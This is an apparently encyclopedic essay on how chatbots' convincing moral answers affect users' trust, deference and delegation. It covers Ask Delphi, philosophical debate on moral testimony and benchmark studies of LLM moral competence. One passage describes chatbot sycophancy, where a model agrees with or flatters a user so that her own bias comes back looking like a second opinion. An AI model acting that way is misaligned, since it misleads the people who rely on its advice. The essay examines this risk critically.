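# Moral simulation in AI systems: how convincing ethical behaviour affects users' trust and delegation

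## What moral simulation, overtrust and over-delegation mean

When a person asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home against his wishes, the reply usually looks like moral reasoning. It sets the father's wishes against his safety, mentions the daughter's exhaustion, and often ends with a recommendation. Such text is an example of moral simulation, which is output from an AI system that has the form of moral reasoning or ethical conduct. The term leaves open whether the system can reason morally. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce language, and which run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

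Four steps can follow the daughter's question, and they are easy to confuse. First, the system gives a convincing answer. Second, she credits it with authority, meaning that she gives its view some weight apart from the reasons it offers. Third, she adopts its view. Fourth, she lets it decide. None of these steps guarantees the next. She may admire the answer and ignore it. She may adopt the view because one of the reasons struck her as good, without considering the chatbot an authority. She may even let it decide without much believing in it, because she is tired of the question.

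So each step needs its own evidence. Researchers can ask readers to rate anonymous answers to find out how convincing they are, and use a questionnaire to find out how much authority people say they grant. Neither method measures reliance, which means acting on or adopting a system's output, not just saying one trusts it. To measure reliance, researchers have to compare people's judgments with and without the advice. To measure delegation, they have to give people the chance to hand over a decision and record whether they do.

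*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on AI advisors, makes similar distinctions. It separates seeking advice from using it, and systems that only advise from systems that act. Systems that act unless a human overrides them fall awkwardly between the two. A chatbot is normally an advisor, but it can end up making the decision if the person has resolved beforehand to do whatever it recommends. The review also reports that people may trust an AI advisor more, and use its advice more, when they believe it can make moral judgements. This connects convincing moral answers to reliance, but the review deals mainly with fields such as finance, medicine and hiring, and the effect may not carry over to a daughter's problem with her father.

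A chat model learns to write moral prose in stages. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, including sermons, advice columns, philosophy papers and arguments from internet forums. They then collect ratings of alternative answers and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also write principles of conduct and train the model towards answers that fit them. Because ratings reflect how good an answer seems to the rater, this training can improve the writing without making the moral arguments sounder when raters cannot tell a sound argument from one that is only well written.

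Moral performance is giving morally acceptable answers, while moral competence is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations, and so reliably in new cases. A competent advisor would reconsider if the father turned out to have only weeks to live, but not if his name turned out to be Robert. The facsimile problem is that it is hard to tell from the answers alone whether a system is competent or reproducing patterns.

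Readers tend to credit a system with competence it lacks. The ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, is the tendency to read more understanding into a program than its mechanism justifies. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that better performance could strengthen the effect, and that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. They add that a machine may have some of the mental capacities people attribute to it, and that each capacity needs to be examined separately.

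Webb Keane, an anthropologist, and Ambuj Tewari, a computer scientist, both at the University of Michigan, explain this authority differently. In an article that the Romanian news site Financiarul summarised in October 2026, they argue that people credit chatbots with authority partly because nobody can follow how they produce an answer. They compare this to older practices such as opening the Bible at random and reading the passage as a reply. Because people can't see how the procedure leads to the answer, the answer seems free of anyone's interests. Keane and Tewari do not claim that most people think AI is divine. Their comparison is suggestive, but it is an analogy, and testing it would require an experiment that varied how much users understood.

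### Ask Delphi

An early public case was Ask Delphi, a website that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle put online in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Visitors typed in a situation and got back a verdict a few words long. The site rated "helping a friend" as good but "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

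The site ran on a language model that the researchers had trained further on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reported that the site received three million unique queries in a few weeks.

Delphi's makers said from early on that they had not built a moral authority. A disclaimer on the demo read: "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." Yejin Choi, who led the work, told GeekWire that the alarm was irrational because people interact in ethically informed ways all the time without becoming authorities over others. She compared training Delphi to teaching a child right from wrong. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought that Delphi deserved authority, but it doesn't address the worry that visitors would grant it some anyway. According to Financiarul's summary,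 Keane and Tewari report that the makers shared that worry.

The way AI2 presented Delphi also invited overtrust. The institute named the model after the most famous oracle in Greece, and its December newsletter described it as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes" (AI2, 2021). According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, AI2 at first billed Delphi as a "moral machine", added the disclaimer within days, and soon after made visitors tick three boxes agreeing to terms before asking a question.

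Much of the criticism was about particular answers. Delphi rated genocide as wrong, but as okay when users added "if it makes everybody happy". It also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. The researchers added filters, which could catch some of these answers.

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) raised an objection that no filter could resolve, calling such a model "unsafe at any accuracy". Delphi's makers said it describes what people happen to think. Talat and colleagues replied that a system which returns verdicts such as "it's wrong" on any situation is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. Nobody is accountable for these prescriptions, since the crowdworkers have no control over new verdicts and the model cannot be held accountable. People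 who disagree also have nobody to argue with, although argument is how a society corrects its moral views.

The point about prescription seems right because of how the output is worded. "Most of our annotators thought this was wrong" would have been a description, and it would have raised the question of who the annotators were. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) argues that users need to know whose moral views a "moral machine" is expressing. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, who made Delphi, later said in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) that the judgements came primarily from educated white Americans. They report that Delphi's verdict on eating with the left hand in India was "it is normal", though many people there find it offensive. They conclude that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions,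 and leave open whether a successor might be.

Ask Delphi is weak evidence of overtrust. It received millions of queries, but many came from people trying to trip it up, and the number of queries doesn't show whether anyone acted on its verdicts.

### Counting errors, and why moral questions resist it

Overtrust is trusting or relying on a system more than its reliability on the question warrants. Where answers can be checked, overtrust can be calculated. If an advisor gets 70 of 100 tax questions right, a user who always follows it makes 30 errors. Whether this is overtrust depends on what else she could have done.

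Suppose 50 of the questions concern ordinary income tax and 50 concern the special rules of her own trade:

| | Advisor right | User right on her own |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax (50 questions) | 45 | 25 |
| Rules of her trade (50 questions) | 25 | 35 |
| Total (100 questions) | 70 | 60 |

She would get 70 right by always following the advisor and 60 by always ignoring it. If she followed it on income tax but trusted herself on her trade, she would get 45 + 35 = 80 right, making 20 errors instead of the 30 she would make by always following it. She overtrusts the advisor only on the trade rules, which its overall accuracy would not show.

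One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. She knew the rules of her trade well enough to catch some of the mistakes, but did not check for them. Someone who checks carefully can be misled too, by a well-made bad argument. A user who never checks an excellent advisor also shows automation bias, but will rarely be harmed by it.

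The same calculation for the care home would require someone to mark the answers, and there is no agreed key to mark them by. Delphi's makers reported that its verdicts matched crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on examples kept out of its training. This measures agreement with a particular group of people, and treating it as a measure of correctness assumes that the group was right. Talat and colleagues challenge that assumption by pointing to prejudice against Roma people, which majorities hold in some parts of Europe. They contrast moral judgments with a famous contest in which visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, which could be checked by weighing the ox.

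Some moral questions have agreed answers. Jiang and colleagues argue that human moral systems have much in common, and one of their tests depends on this. They combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3%. The test works because the researchers set the answers in advance and few readers would dispute them. Moral advice also includes factual claims, such as those about consent law or the course of dementia, and mistakes in those can be counted. But decent, well-informed people disagree about the daughter's remaining question, and she can learn very little from an advisor's record on property rights about how far to trust its answer here.

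### Three signs that need no answer key

Researchers can still look for overtrust indirectly, for example by testing whether people follow opposite advice on the same question. Suppose an experimenter describes a dilemma to a large group of people and randomly gives each person advice either for or against acting. If 60% of those advised to act approve of acting, compared with 40% of those advised against it, then at least 20 in every 100 people would have answered differently had they received the other advice. If the dilemma has a right answer, some of the advice pushed people away from it, and researchers can tell this without knowing which advice was wrong. Experimenters have found this pattern with ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem, the choice of whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

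The result shows that the advice influenced people, but it doesn't explain why. Each version may have contained a respectable argument, and it is reasonable to let such an argument decide a finely balanced question. The design so far also can't show whether the effect is specific to machines. To test that, the experimenter needs another group who read the same words but believe a human wrote them.

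A more telling sign is reliance that does not respond to the quality of the reasons. An experimenter can test for this by giving the same recommendation with a careful argument, a poor one, or none. If people adopt the view equally often in all three conditions, the argument is probably not what persuades them. That suggests moral deference, which is adopting a moral view because the advisor recommends it and not because one sees the reasons for it. But readers may have missed the flaw in the poor argument, the bare recommendation may have prompted them to think for themselves, and a small experiment can easily fail to detect a real difference. Deference may also be sensible if the person has good grounds to think that the advisor's judgment on the matter is better than her own. People who do respond to the argument may still be at risk, because they may be responding to its length and polish.

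The last sign is that people delegate the judgment. The daughter stops asking for considerations and asks for a verdict (oracle use), or she lets a system choose without her. This sign is the easiest to observe but the hardest to interpret, because people sometimes delegate to escape blame or because they would be just as willing to toss a coin, and neither requires trust in the system.

Delegation also becomes over-delegation only when a person hands over a decision that she should make or answer for, and an experiment can't measure whether she should. Few people would mind if she let a chatbot choose which of two equally good charities got her last ten dollars. But the father in the care home might mind a great deal, because he could reasonably want the decision to come from someone who knows him and to whom he can complain.

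## Arguments for and against deferring to a machine on moral questions

Philosophers were debating moral advice from machines well before chatbots could give it. Some wanted to build an artificial moral advisor, an AI system that advises a person on what is right. Others, mostly without machines in mind, argued that people should not accept a moral view just because someone tells them it is true. Both debates bear on the daughter's case, because a chatbot could give her excellent advice and she could still be wrong to let it settle the matter.

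### The case for an artificial moral advisor

One argument for deferring to a machine is that people often fail to meet their own moral standards. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) imagined a system that would monitor the conditions affecting a person's moral decisions, point out her biases and advise her according to her own values. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed the idea with the example of someone who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup. She doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up, and she has no time to find out, so she often picks the wrong bin.

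Their advisor would start by learning the user's principles, which she could state herself or the software could infer from her answers to a set of questions. It would then collect the facts relevant to those principles and rank the options by how well each one satisfies the principles. Its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do". The advisor is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the outcome and feels no passion about it. It would be similarly detached but would take its values from the user, within limits set by moral experts. For example, it would not advise anyone on killing or stealing.

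A machine advisor would be available for every decision, including hurried ones. It would give the same advice whenever the principles and facts were the same, and disgust or anger would not sway it. It could also estimate consequences that people judge poorly. In the 1990s, governments imposed military quarantines for outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India, but not for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which cause more illness and death. Giubilini and Savulescu think this happened because people react more strongly to sudden disasters than to steady losses, and that software could help policymakers correct for it. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) makes a similar argument for medicine, using the allocation of donated kidneys as its test case.

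A chatbot lacks some of this design's advantages. It usually answers without finding out the user's principles. Its output is partly random, so the daughter may get different advice if she asks again. It also learned from human writing, including the prejudices in it. The advantages that Giubilini and Savulescu list are mostly predictions about software that nobody had built, so researchers have to check them for each system that people consult.

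Even the original design leaves open how users would respond to unwelcome advice. Suppose a strict utilitarian, who thinks she should always do whatever produces the most good overall, learns from the advisor that she should give away half her income. Giubilini and Savulescu expect her to think again. She might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much, and they count this reflection as a strength of the advisor. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, point out that she may instead have lowered her standards. Both descriptions fit her behaviour, so choosing between them requires knowing her reasons.

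In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich (2011) argues that people have a duty to become morally better, but that evolution limits how much they can improve because they inherit traits such as favouritism towards kin and hostility to outsiders. He argues that machines without an evolutionary past would not share those limits, and concludes that humans should build morally superior machines and then let themselves die out.

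Few readers will accept his conclusion, but his premises also support a milder one that is harder to dismiss, that a machine should decide moral questions if it judges them better than people do. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, find a similar view in a 1995 paper by Gips, who suggested that machines could be better moral reasoners because they are impartial and consistent, and that they should guide human decisions.

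This milder argument assumes that the machine is more likely than people to be right. Even on Dietrich's terms, this is doubtful for an LLM, which has no evolutionary past but learned from the writing of people who do. The argument also assumes that people could know the machine was more reliable, but they may not be able to tell from its answers alone whether it will judge the next case well. Finally, it assumes that what matters in a moral decision is that the right thing happens, no matter who works it out. Many philosophers reject this assumption, even when the advisor is human.

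### What is wrong with taking someone's word

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks whether you may decide if eating meat is wrong by asking a friend and trusting her answer. Nobody objects to trusting her on whether animals can suffer, or to hearing and assessing her arguments. Accepting her verdict alone seems different. Hills calls a moral claim made without supporting reasons "pure" moral testimony.

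Suppose Tom gives up meat because his friend Ruth told him that eating it is wrong, and for no other reason. Suppose too that Ruth is right. Hills's explanation of what Tom lacks, which Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw from her later work, runs roughly like this:

1. To understand why an action is wrong, a person has to grasp the reasons that make it wrong.
2. Someone who accepts a bare verdict learns at most that the action is wrong, because nobody else can do the grasping for him.
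3. A good person needs this understanding, both to justify his conduct to others and to act well in new cases.
4. So someone who relies on bare verdicts lacks something that a good person needs.

When a host offers Tom oysters, he doesn't know whether Ruth's verdict covers them, because he doesn't know whether she objected to the pain, the killing or the carbon emissions. When his sister asks why he has changed his diet, he can only refer her to Ruth. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to a person who merely has access to one. Tom has access to Ruth, much as anyone with a phone now has access to a chatbot.

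Other philosophers locate the fault in Tom's character. Howell, as Landes, Voinea and Uszkai report him, assumes that virtues develop through practice, like skill on a musical instrument. Deferring removes an occasion for practice, so Tom may do what a compassionate person would do without becoming more compassionate. Crisp holds that moral thought is something to aspire to, and that deference conflicts with practical wisdom, the ability to see for oneself what a situation requires. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* also describes a Kantian explanation, in which Tom acts in accordance with his duty but does so because of what Ruth said, not because it is his duty.

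Another objection is that Tom's vegetarianism is inauthentic. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) attribute this argument to Brick in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Its natural premise is that a person's moral convictions should express what he himself cares about. Tom's express what Ruth cares about, and if she took up hunting, he would have no reason of his own to stay vegetarian.

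Landes, Voinea and Uszkai describe an objection from Fileva, who argues that everyone has a duty to help correct the community's moral views, and that someone who only accepts verdicts is free-riding on those who think the questions through.

### When deferring is reasonable

These arguments show that Tom is missing something, but not that he should have ignored Ruth. The 2013 blog post *testimony and moral understanding*, a reply to Hills, grants that testimony gives knowledge without understanding, but argues that this makes it less than ideal rather than bad. If Tom had ignored Ruth, he would have had neither knowledge nor understanding. He would still be eating meat, which we are supposing is wrong, and animals would have been harmed because he relied only on his own judgment. He can also accept her view now and ask for her reasons later.

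The reply depends on Tom having good reason to trust Ruth. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) describes a man who relies on a woman to identify sexist behaviour because she has experienced more of it and may be better at spotting it. The essay contrasts this with the meat case, where both friends are equally able to work out the answer.

Another reason to defer is that people's own interests can bias their moral judgments. Someone who loves steak has reason to distrust their own conclusion that eating it is fine. A daughter exhausted from caring for a parent would get relief if the parent moved to a care home, so she may sensibly want the view of someone who has nothing to gain.

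It doesn't follow that she should get that view from a chatbot. The man can see that Sally has relevant experience without checking each of her verdicts. The daughter would need a comparable reason to trust the chatbot, and fluent prose is a poor one. The chatbot may also be prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, lists this as a risk of artificial moral experts and observes that good friends and teachers encourage us to question our ideas. If the daughter's message shows which answer she wants, a sycophantic reply repeats her own bias while appearing to be a second opinion.

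### Indifference to truth and lack of moral agency

Landes, Francis and Everett cite a 2024 paper by Hicks and co-authors for the view that LLMs are "bullshitters", a term philosophers use for people who speak without caring whether what they say is true. On this view, an LLM has no commitment to truth because it produces text according to what is statistically likely, so its output gives no reason to believe anything.

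An LLM's lack of concern for truth does not by itself make its moral verdicts unreliable. Thermometers have no such concern either, and people rightly rely on them. But people can check a thermometer against freezing water, and they have no comparable check for contested moral verdicts. A friend's sincerity gives some reason to trust her before anyone has examined her record, whereas trust in an LLM has to rest entirely on evidence about how it performs.

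Another objection is that a machine that feels nothing cannot understand why suffering matters, so it is not a moral agent and has no standing to advise on moral questions. Dietrich would accept part of this, since he treats sympathy as the central ingredient of morality and thinks engineers would have to build it into his machines. Giubilini and Savulescu concede less, saying that if approving of an action is partly emotional, their advisor cannot supply the emotion with which a user endorses its advice.

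Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, gives the functional reply. He assumes that LLMs have no consciousness, genuine understanding or moral agency, but argues that the decision to use them should depend on whether they reliably behave, across a wide range of cases, roughly as a human moral agent would. They should respond to morally relevant facts, remain open to correction and give explanations that satisfy the people affected. He proposes ten criteria for judging their behaviour and illustrates them with a driverless public bus.

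This is persuasive for the bus, because pedestrians need it to behave well and would gain little if it had an inner life. Advice to the daughter raises a problem that the bus does not. Brophy acknowledges that an LLM often constructs its explanation after the decision, so the reasons on her screen may not be what produced the recommendation. If she defers because the explanation sounded careful, she is trusting a process she hasn't seen.

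Even a system that met all ten criteria would not solve Tom's problem, since he could follow its perfect verdicts for years without understanding any of them. It is still an open empirical question whether any LLM meets the criteria, and Brophy admits that several of the capacities are hard to measure precisely in real-world settings.

### Loss of moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people acquire moral skills by practising them repeatedly and under the right conditions, so the skills are likely to weaken if machines take over the practice. She adds that people who could not act justly without machines would be diminished as creatures. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai apply this argument to artificial moral advisors. They argue that someone who has only followed an advisor's verdicts will judge no better after losing it than she did before she had it, and possibly worse.

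Whether losing moral skill would be bad for someone with a permanent and reliable advisor is a question of value, but O'Neill and colleagues emphasise that whether the loss happens at all is a question of fact. The philosophers who raise it argue mainly from analogy, and their analogies point in both directions. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite research linking reliance on satellite navigation to a worse sense of direction, as well as research on professional Go players, whose play improved after they observed how AI programs play. Drivers follow the instructions, whereas Go players study the moves and then have to play without the machine. If moral judgement is similar, the harm will depend on whether people follow the machine's advice or study it.

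A direct test would have to run for months. Researchers could randomly assign some people to take their own moral problems to a chatbot and others to work through theirs without one, then withdraw the chatbot and give everyone unfamiliar cases. They could record whether people notice the relevant considerations and whether their verdicts change when a relevant fact changes, since there would be no agreed answers to score against.

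O'Neill and colleagues think that nobody should release an ethics assistant without good evidence that it does not erode these abilities. But developers had already released chatbots, and Richter notes that people consult them on moral questions although developers did not design them for this purpose.

### Many users and few advisors

Unlike one person advising another, a popular chatbot can mislead millions of people in the same direction. O'Neill and colleagues worry that widespread use of ethics assistants could make moral views more uniform and so limit moral progress. They also think designers' choices will inevitably have some influence on the advice. Richter cites research in which recent ChatGPT models gave rather utilitarian answers, a leaning that may guide users without their noticing. Richter also warns that others could use such systems to shift public opinion.

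If everyone follows the same advisor, each person could become more reliable while the group becomes less so. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out (an example of Condorcet's jury theorem). If all 101 instead follow one advisor who is right 80% of the time, each voter is more reliable than before, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time. Real people's errors are far from independent, since they read the same newspapers and grow up in the same traditions, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

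Defenders of artificial advisors can answer that personalised advice would preserve variety. Savulescu and Maslen claim this for a system that works from each user's own values. O'Neill and colleagues reply that personalised systems might instead polarise people, and that uniformity would remain a risk if the systems influenced everyone in similar ways. Nobody can settle by argument which effect would dominate.

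### Why good reasons stay good whoever offers them

Most of these objections are weaker if the user weighs the machine's reasons instead of accepting its verdict. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai illustrate this with two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij, who have a running joke that the statistics in each other's new papers are a mess. One day Rahij makes the joke, and Sonja thinks back over her draft and realises that she did make a mistake. Rahij was not sincere and knew nothing about the error, but Sonja still learned something because her evidence was her own analysis rather than his word.

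Moral reasons work the same way. Suppose a chatbot points out to the daughter that her father refused the care home before his two falls, and that she hasn't asked him since. If that is a good reason to talk to him again, it is equally good whatever its source. She knows about the falls and can judge for herself what they change. The chatbot's indifference to truth and lack of feeling no longer matter much, because her belief does not rest on its authority. She also gains the understanding that Tom lacked and some practice in moral judgement.

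Users can still be misled when they weigh a chatbot's reasons for themselves. Some reasons depend on facts that users have to take on trust, such as how quickly dementia usually progresses. A chatbot can also mislead them by presenting good reasons for only one side. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2017) proposes software that would offer users arguments based on theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. Including arguments from rival theories might make the advice less one-sided, though a user could still accept a bad argument. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer Socratic advisors, which question users instead of telling them what to do.

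The same change of mind can therefore be a gain or a loss. If the daughter decides against the move after reading a chatbot's reply, we can't tell from her decision whether she was persuaded by an argument or took the chatbot's word. Most of the objections to her using the chatbot depend on which it was. This is why Landes, Francis and Everett designed experiments to distinguish deference from attention to reasons.

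They also point out that being persuaded by reasons and trusting the person who gives them can mix. Someone may decide against buying an expensive mountain bike partly because a friend reminds him that his ride to work is flat, and partly because he trusts the friend. He may not know how much each mattered, so asking him won't settle it.

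## What tests of the models show about their moral reasoning

Whether the daughter trusts a chatbot too much depends partly on how good the chatbot is. Her question has no agreed answer, so researchers can't measure the chatbot's quality by counting mistakes. Many instead test whether a model's answers change when a morally important detail changes and stay the same when only unimportant details do.

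The results conflict, partly because the tests measure different things. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use very different definitions of moral competence, so their results differ on whether models have it.

### Performance without competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* that current tests can establish moral performance but not moral competence. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report on the paper, illustrates the difference with a student who copies the right answer from a neighbour in an exam. The student has performed well, but his mark is little evidence of how he will do next time.

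Competence matters even to someone who only wants good answers, because nobody can check in advance every case a model will handle. Joshua May and his co-authors think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, according to UAB Reporter (2026), which is published by the university where May teaches philosophy. One use the group has in mind is deciding who receives an organ transplant.

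The facsimile problem makes moral competence hard to establish. Models learn from writing that includes the standard moral dilemmas and philosophers' discussions of them, so a good answer to the trolley problem may be reworked from old answers. Haas and her co-authors propose adversarial tests, which use cases that a model is unlikely to have seen and in which following a familiar pattern would produce a wrong answer.

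Moral questions also involve many considerations, and their importance depends on context. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model has to distinguish details that matter from those that don't, so the group wants testers to vary one detail of a case at a time and see whether the answer changes.

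A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to morality. In some research, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. A tester who sees a changed verdict has to rule out such effects before concluding that the moral detail caused the change.

### A worked test

One of the group's cases shows how such a test could work. A man is infertile, so his father offers to donate sperm to him and his wife. The child would be the husband's genetic half-sibling. A model that has learned to associate reproduction within a family with incest might condemn this, but the genetic parents are not related and nobody has sex with a relative. There may be other reasons for concern, such as the effect on the family.

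Suppose a tester writes a version in which all the adults have agreed and the clinic appointment is on a Monday. She then makes two more versions. In one, the wife has not been told whose sperm it is. In the other, the appointment is on a Tuesday. She puts each version to three models 100 times and counts how often they approve. The figures here are invented:

| | All agreed, Monday | Wife not told | All agreed, Tuesday |
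|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 5 | 84 |
| Model B | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Model C | 85 | 5 | 40 |

All three models look the same on the original case, the only one many benchmarks would include. Only Model A's verdict depends on the deception but not on the day of the appointment. Model B gives the steadiest answers, so it would score highest on a test of consistency alone, but its answers are steady because they don't account for someone deceiving the wife. Model C's verdict depends on the deception, but it also changes when the appointment moves.

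Even Model A may not be competent, because it could have learned to associate phrases like "not told" with disapproval. The tester could check this with another version, in which the wife asked not to know who the donor was. If approval rises again, this shortcut is a less likely explanation. Adding versions can't rule out every shortcut, but each new version makes it harder for a model to pass without responding to the moral point.

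The tester has to decide which details matter, and people will not always agree. Most would say that the wife's consent matters and the day of the week doesn't. They may disagree about whether it matters that the child will never learn the truth. If the tester uses only details that everyone agrees on, she leaves out the questions people most want advice about.

We usually consider a person morally competent if her views are well reasoned and fit her own values, but the same chatbot may advise patients, students and soldiers in countries with different moral traditions. Haas and her co-authors call this the problem of pluralism. According to Okdiario, the group suggests that a model could present the range of answers a particular community finds reasonable, or switch moral frameworks when the user specifies a cultural or professional setting. Testing this would require separate evaluations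 for different cultures, which the group thinks may take a global initiative.

May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. He mainly objects that people already speak of models' "moral expertise" when nobody has a test for it.

### Do the models notice what matters?

Like Delphi's makers, many researchers check whether a model's verdict matches the one most people give. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar question whether these tests are good enough for models that will advise people or act for them. Some researchers look at the reasons a model gives, but Snoswell and his co-authors found that they tend to check surface features such as consistency, not whether the reasons support the decision.

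Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this complaint more precise by distinguishing between predicting how a population's judgements on a moral question will be distributed and reaching a judgement by correctly applying a moral theory's principles to the relevant features of the case. A model can do either without the other. For example, a questionnaire might show that a model gives great weight to harm. It wouldn't show whether the model could apply the utilitarian principle of adding up the harm to everyone affected, or the Kantian principle of not using a person merely as a means, even to reduce total harm.

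Models' moral reasoning is difficult to test. Researchers have no shared dataset that sets out what each moral theory implies in particular cases, so every benchmark uses its own version. There is also no general method for identifying the morally relevant features of a new situation, which anyone must do before applying a principle to it.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral competence into five parts: finding the morally relevant features, weighing their importance, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what further information is needed. They then asked six LLMs and a group of ordinary people to do all five for the same short stories. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

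In their first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of answers about 12 stories from published research and chose the better one on each of the five parts. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any part, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Four of the models also did better at naming missing information. The researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers for each story, which made the comparison harder for the models.

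Published stories make the moral problem easier to find, however, because their writers leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that point to it. The stories may also have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than ordinary people at finding the relevant features. The other three models did not differ significantly from ordinary people.

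Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the differences were modest. They scored the answers with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a number $\beta$ for its strength. The chance that competitor $i$ beats competitor $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The scale sets the human answers at zero. On finding relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 in the first experiment, which used published stories, and −0.35 in the second, which used new ones. At those scores, its answer would beat the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

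It's also hard to say what caused the drop. The stories in the second experiment were new as well as messier, and most of the judges lived in Britain, while most in the first were North American. GPT-4o had edited the new stories, which could conceivably have made them easier for it. The researchers acknowledge that style may have affected the judges too. A cleaner test would give the same judges tidy and messy versions of the same new stories.

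In the second experiment, at least one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was also relatively good at identifying missing information, and did better at it than the human answers. But the prompt asked every model what else it would want to know, and the daughter probably won't ask the chatbot that. If it recommends a care home without finding out whether her father could afford help at home, it may have given her bad advice, even if it could have identified the missing information when asked.

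### The case that models reason better than their scores suggest

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*, has since argued that tests like these often make models look worse than they are. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) claim that ordinary training methods have made "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning a solved problem". They grant that there are hard philosophical questions about whether a model judges for the right reasons, but they disagree with researchers who say that experiments have shown the models' moral reasoning to be poor.

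Zhu and Lazar's main evidence comes from reanalysing MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents the benchmark as a way to evaluate how models reason as well as what they conclude. For each dilemma, a philosopher listed what a good analysis should include, and another AI system checks the model's answer against the list. Zhu and Lazar rescored the answers of 13 models on the 500 public dilemmas and found an average score of 70.9 out of 100.

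They think this comparison is unfair because the philosophers and the models did different jobs. The philosophers wrote checklists, while the models wrote essays. A good essay doesn't mention every relevant consideration, so leaving some out does not show that the writer is unaware of them. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists captured these shares of what the philosophers had listed:

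| Model | Score of its checklist | Score of its essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a much smaller model) | 86.2 | 53.5 |

The models' checklists also contained points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar compared the lists on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. Across 11 models, they still counted 5,748 points found only in the models' lists and 2,542 found only in the philosophers'.

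Finally, they examined how the philosophers had written their lists. MoReBench's instructions require each item to be something that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the items broke this rule, usually because they were too specific or combined several requirements. It proposed more general wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. With the new wording, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16 points.

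This is good evidence that a low MoReBench score doesn't mean a model fails to recognise the moral considerations in a case. It also partly answers the worry raised by the earlier experiments, since the tested models were newer and the philosophers' lists set a more detailed standard than a lay reader's preference.

The result is weaker evidence that the models can weigh those considerations. Making an item more general makes it easier to satisfy, so some increase was inevitable. AI systems decided which items were too specific, rewrote them and marked the answers. The largest group of points found only in the models' lists concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not be moral considerations.

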